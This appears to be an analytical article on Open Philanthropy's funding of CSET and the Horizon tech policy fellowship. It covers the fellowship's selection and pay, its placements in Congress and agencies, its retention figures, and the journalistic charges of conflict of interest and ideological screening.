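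Open Philanthropy and CSET also had personal ties. Helen Toner, who was on CSET's founding team, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. She took over from Murdick in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, and CSET's profile *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director.

In response, CSET spokesperson Tessa Baker told Politico that the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized AI's present harms as well as its long-term risks. Murdick has also argued that long-term funding lets researchers choose the most important topics without having to produce short-term results for a donor.

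This is a good answer to the charge that the foundation dictates findings. The semiconductor papers support it to some extent, since a centre that simply repeated its donor's stated fears would probably not have proposed ways to preserve an American lead. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the foundation influences which subjects get studied. The foundation meant the main 2021 grant particularly for work on security and AI, and it specified the subject of the biosecurity project. Baker told The Hoya that the donor's trust in CSET to pursue the mission set out in the grant agreement was fundamental to expanding the grant. Researchers may fully control their conclusions about AI and security but have much less freedom to decide that Washington should worry about something else.

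### Smaller grants for people

Open Philanthropy also funded individuals and training programmes directly. The five grants or groups of grants below total about $2.4 million, roughly a fortieth of what CSET received from its original grant and the two later ones.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Gap it left |
|---|---:|---|---|
| AI policy scholarships (March 2020) | $593,540 | Study and career exploration in AI policy | Recipients still had to find a policy job |
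| Wilson Center | $291,214 | A pilot AI policy training programme | Training alone did not provide a salaried post |
| George Washington University | $450,000 over two years | A fellowship on innovation policy and national security | It supported a fellowship at only one institution |
| Biosecurity fellowships (January 2023) | $520,252 | Work and study by people early in their careers | They did not cover AI, and recipients arranged their own plans |
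| Individuals in biosecurity | About $540,285 | Work and study related to biosecurity | It did not cover AI or supply a host office |

The scholarships show the limits of paying for education. When Open Philanthropy published *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*, it was still waiting to learn whether some applicants would accept their scholarships, partly because they did not yet know which graduate schools would admit them. Even if they earned a degree, employers might still want policy experience.

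The Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, could offer a quicker way to gain knowledge, but Open Philanthropy funded only a pilot there. The grant description mentions no jobs for the people trained. The grant to George Washington University was more like the later programme because it supported a fellowship. Good Ventures lists that grant under biosecurity, though its subject was innovation policy and national security more broadly.

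Biosecurity had a similar problem. *Biosecurity Fellowships* describes Open Philanthropy's help for early-career work and study, and the foundation offered comparable support in a separate round. This suited people who already knew what they wanted to do, but someone leaving a laboratory without contacts in Washington would also have needed an introduction to an office willing to take them. The 2023 awards came after the foundation's own fellows had started work, so it evidently saw individual grants as a complement to placements.

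### How CSET led to the fellowship

Remco Zwetsloot encountered the missing step while helping to build CSET. He had a doctorate in political science and had worked briefly as a contractor at OpenAI. At CSET he ran a team studying the AI workforce, including how the government could get more scientists and engineers. He also helped recruit the centre's staff in 2019, as he recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

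Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and Zwetsloot found them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire someone with policy experience and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical applicants and introduce them to people, but there were few programmes he could send them to. By his account, Washington was losing people who already had knowledge and interest because nobody would give them a first job. A fellowship could reduce the risk to employers by training the applicants and paying for a trial period.

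This argument is more specific than the foundation's general case for talent, and it comes from someone who had to make the hiring decisions. But it is one recruiter's recollection, told after he had founded an organization to solve the problem. CSET's practice also suggests a cheaper remedy, teaching AI to people who already know how government works. Its best-known alumni may not show what a fellowship for newcomers could achieve, since Matheny had been a senior official, Buchanan was an established academic and Khan had a decade of legal experience.

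Zwetsloot knew Open Philanthropy a little through its funding of CSET. When he proposed a fellowship for the people he had been unable to place, the foundation agreed to support it as a trial.

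## The fellowship's design, its placement record and the conflict-of-interest dispute

The trial depended on finding people whom Washington offices would accept and who might then stay. Most of the programme's design follows from those two requirements.

### Selection, training and pay

The foundation expected to weigh "fit" and soft skills more heavily than knowledge when choosing fellows. It could teach a newcomer how congressional committees divide their work, but it could do much less for someone who communicated badly or could not work with people they disagreed with. Fellows still needed some technical background, because host organizations would expect it. The foundation thought people in Washington defined technical expertise more loosely than people in San Francisco did, so experience in health technology could count as relevant to AI or biosecurity. A recent graduate might need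 only a few relevant courses or a term paper.

Training then gave participants the knowledge they lacked. For the second round, which led to placements in 2023, Open Philanthropy planned ten weeks of part-time training for people bound for agencies and think tanks. It took seven to ten hours a week, mostly online, so participants could keep their jobs or finish their degrees, and ended with a weekend in Washington. They studied how government institutions work, practised policy writing and identified offices to approach. Participants bound for Congress instead trained full-time in Washington for three weeks.

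The programme then helped participants find a first job, support that Zwetsloot had found lacking while recruiting for CSET. Staff introduced participants to people who had worked at possible hosts, commented on their applications, coached them for interviews and put them in touch with hiring managers. Participants still had to secure a placement themselves. Those on the agency and think tank tracks had two months after training to find one, and anyone who didn't left the programme.

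Junior fellows, all at think tanks, initially received six months' funding and other fellows a year's, with a possible second term. In the second round, the standard stipend was $70,000 for junior fellows and $105,000 for the rest, plus $15,000 a year towards health care. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this was a compromise, because he did not want low pay to put people off, but high pay might attract people who would never work for a government salary afterwards. The filter is sensible, but it complicates any later claim about retention, because a programme that screens out people likely to leave will keep most of its alumni whatever its training adds.

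The foundation also saw value in fellows who tried policy work and then left for a technology company or an effective altruist organization, because they would take an understanding of policymaking with them. It wanted more "translators" between communities, such as researchers and officials, or effective altruists and everyone else. This fits a strategy of keeping options open, but failure is hard to recognize when almost any later career in the field could count as a success.

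Muehlhauser told prospective applicants in 2021 that the foundation would probably want to fund more fellowships of this kind. If it did not, he thought the most likely reason would be a shortage of staff and contractors to do this time-consuming work. He was also unsure how many suitable people would apply, but he did not mention a shortage of money.

### The first cohort

All 15 finalists in the first round found a host. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, so only a third started inside government. Open Philanthropy put the total cost, including other programme costs, at $2,869,940, or about $191,000 a fellow.

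The perfect placement rate is good evidence that the organizers chose employable people and had useful contacts. It is weaker evidence of demand, because the hosts did not pay the fellows' salaries.

Open Philanthropy's published biographies of the fellows suggest that the programme did much more for some than for others. Max Katz fits Zwetsloot's description of a technical person without a way into policy. He had a doctorate in physics and had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, helping the Department of Energy use its supercomputers, before he joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office to work on technology and energy. But Jess Rogers, who went to the Pentagon, was a nonproliferation lawyer who had already worked at the State Department. Joseph Keller, the former AAAS fellow, had since managed relations with Congress and federal agencies for the American Psychological Association. Krystal Jackson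 joined a CSET project where she had previously held a different fellowship. The programme may have moved these three into better posts, but it almost certainly did not introduce them to policy.

Zwetsloot, when asked for highlights of the first year, mentioned a fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services who helped run its programme of free home COVID tests and masks. The fellow's office was new and might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. Zwetsloot expected most of the benefits to be slower and vaguer, and to come from having enough people who could answer policymakers' questions about technology.

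### The handover to Horizon

Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity for one, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project while he ran it. He said the plan was always to create a separate organization with the foundation as one of several donors. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence. Open Philanthropy gave it launch grants, and other early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Its fundraising policy is to refuse money for the fellowship from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes.

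Moskovitz and Tuna continued to fund Horizon through their foundation, Good Ventures. It gave $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in that first year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). Horizon's 2024 funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable that year. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which donors recommend the grants but tax filings name only the manager. These entries therefore don't show how much Horizon still depended on its first patron, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked him about that dependence in 2023.

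Horizon has grown quickly. In a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that by January 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was training and placing another 35, its largest cohort. It called staff capacity the biggest bottleneck to expanding further, much as Muehlhauser had expected.

### Retention and the missing comparison

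In July 2026 Horizon told applicants that over 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a copy of the call for the 2027 cohort. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written earlier, when Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, gives a retention rate of 100% in policy and public service. The later figure may be lower because some alumni left between the two counts or because it uses a stricter definition. Both counts treat a think tank job as a success, and neither measures how long people stayed or how much responsibility they gained.

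Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends donating to Horizon. Its staff interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service and planned to stay in it. Other people in Washington policy told the staff that Horizon was good at securing placements. Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The interviews are some evidence that the programme changes decisions, but they covered too few fellows to represent the whole group, and people tend to speak well of an organization that has just paid their salary.

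These records don't include a comparison group of similar people who did not take part, so nobody can tell how many fellows would have entered policy anyway. Horizon looks for people who want policy careers, and some of those it turns away probably enter the field another way.

The cost of each person the programme added to policy depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. To illustrate with invented shares, if half of the first 15 fellows would have done so, the programme added the equivalent of 7.5 people, at about $383,000 each. If four in five would have, it added three people, at about $957,000 each. Either cost would be a bargain if one of the added people later prevented a serious mistake, and a waste if none of them affected any decision. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of moving people like Rogers and Keller into more useful posts.

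Horizon could estimate the fellowship's effect more precisely by following up applicants who narrowly missed selection. If 60% of them had policy jobs two years later, compared with 90% of fellows, the fellowship would probably have raised the share in policy jobs by about 30 percentage points. The comparison wouldn't show whether the additional people improved any policy.

### What journalists documented

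Bordelon's investigation for Politico, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, brought the fellowship to wider notice in October 2023. Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

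These placements are well documented, partly because Horizon named fellows and hosts on its own website. Bordelon made the larger claim that Open Philanthropy's network was steering Washington towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. He inferred the fellows' part in this from where they worked and who paid them. The article's clearest example of someone promoting a policy is Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher rather than a fellow, who said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the investigation in Fortune four days later, stated the inference about fellows as fact, writing that they were "directly influencing AI policy".

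Three host offices described more limited roles. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's spokesperson said his fellow was concentrating on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which has some provisions on AI research. The committee had since hired the fellow full-time. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply.

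A senator's office is unlikely to tell a reporter that an outsider wrote its policy, so these answers cannot settle the matter. If true, they are awkward for the foundation, because it had listed drafting legislation among the tasks of congressional fellows and its theory of change requires people with technical knowledge to affect decisions eventually. If the fellows had little influence in 2023, the case for the programme depends on what they do later.

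Two years after Politico's report, the Washington Examiner connected fellows to a particular policy, export controls on advanced chips, citing two profiles on Horizon's website. One fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, had worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, and researched whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to continue in government.

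The profiles are better evidence than a list of placements, because they describe the work. But they do not show that either fellow changed a policy, and staff at the bureau would study export controls regardless of who paid them. The Examiner's third example is weaker. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow while his office and Elizabeth Warren's were drafting letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most powerful chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped, so only the timing links the fellow to the bill.

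### The charge of a conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows did. He told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. In his view, the AI industry was placing its own people in Congress, where they might write the laws that governed it. Open Philanthropy was connected to the industry through Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and its own $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that routing the money through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide its origin, and he called for full disclosure.

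Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that the foundation, its funders or its grantees were acting for profit. He said the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised that any return on the Anthropic investment would go to his philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost the largest companies most. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would do the opposite, because only a few companies could comply.

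Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policies and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. Both men pointed out that AAAS and TechCongress also pay for fellows in Congress. Horizon gave the Examiner a similar answer in 2025, adding that its donors and fellows came from across the political spectrum. The newspaper counted nine fellows Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

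The accusation of financial self-interest is weak, since Moskovitz and Tuna had already committed to giving away most of their wealth. But that doesn't answer Stretton's point about policy interests. Open Philanthropy wanted the government to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and it paid for people to work on AI in Congress. The comparison with older fellowships is a partial defence. AAAS represents scientists, who have an interest in research budgets, so a strict version of Stretton's rule would also exclude some long-accepted placements. However, AAAS is a large membership society, while Horizon started with one dominant donor. Skaggs's remedy seems more practical than Stretton's. Horizon already meets half of it by publishing where its fellows work, and could meet the rest by publishing what share of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

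### Changing criteria for selection

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico in 2023 that neither organization screened fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. In 2021, however, the foundation wanted "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist interests and priorities. Technology Policy Fellowship staff told prospective applicants that they were particularly excited to support people who shared the foundation's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, and said this distinguished the programme from AAAS and TechCongress. The application form asked how candidates' plans aligned with the foundation's goals.

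The wording softened over time. A programme document from August 2022 still mentioned candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also stated that "ideological diversity" was welcome and that no particular worldview was expected. By October 2023 that language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Binghamton University's copy of the call for the 2027 cohort is addressed to people with expertise in a technology who wish to apply it to policy problems, and does not mention long-term or catastrophic risk.

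The 2023 denials may have accurately described practice at the time, and a person can care about catastrophic risk while thinking it unlikely. But the fellows then in Congress had almost certainly applied in 2021 or 2022, when the programme carried the foundation's name and openly favoured people who shared its interests. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening them, but the people who did were working from the foundation's stated preferences.

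The fellows selected were a varied group. Michael Yang, one of the first 15, had researched algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology. Jackson had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau. Both were interested in the kind of present harm that critics accused the network of neglecting. The broader criteria make Horizon's independence more believable, but a fellow chosen for expertise alone is less likely to share the worries that led Open Philanthropy to start the programme.

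### Agency placements after 2025

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 put the programme's relations with federal agencies at risk. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. A White House that took this view might have been expected to turn away Horizon's fellows because of the programme's history.

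There is little sign that it closed the agencies to fellows. A notice for the 2027 cohort at Rutgers University lists the White House, the Department of War and the Department of Commerce as past hosts, though such lists combine several years and might not show a drop in 2025. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a graduate who was to start at a think tank that June before moving to the executive branch. The think tank placement might reflect a delay at the agency, but Zwetsloot had described fellows splitting their time between two hosts as early as 2023.

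By the summer of 2026 Horizon was recruiting specifically for agencies. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Applicants must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers those who have a security clearance. The new fellowship pays far more than the original did, and the standard programme has added a better-paid senior level.

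| Level | Second round, 2023 placements | Standard fellowship, 2027 | Rapid Response, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Junior fellow | $70,000 | $78,000 | Not offered |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $130,000 | $170,000–$200,000+ |
| Senior fellow | Not offered | $190,000+ | From $250,000 |

These salaries conflict with Zwetsloot's original reason for modest pay, because someone earning $250,000 may well not accept a government salary afterwards. That matters less if the purpose is to get expert help to an agency this year. The change suits a funder that thinks transformative AI may be close, but it makes retention a poor measure of whether the new fellowship works.
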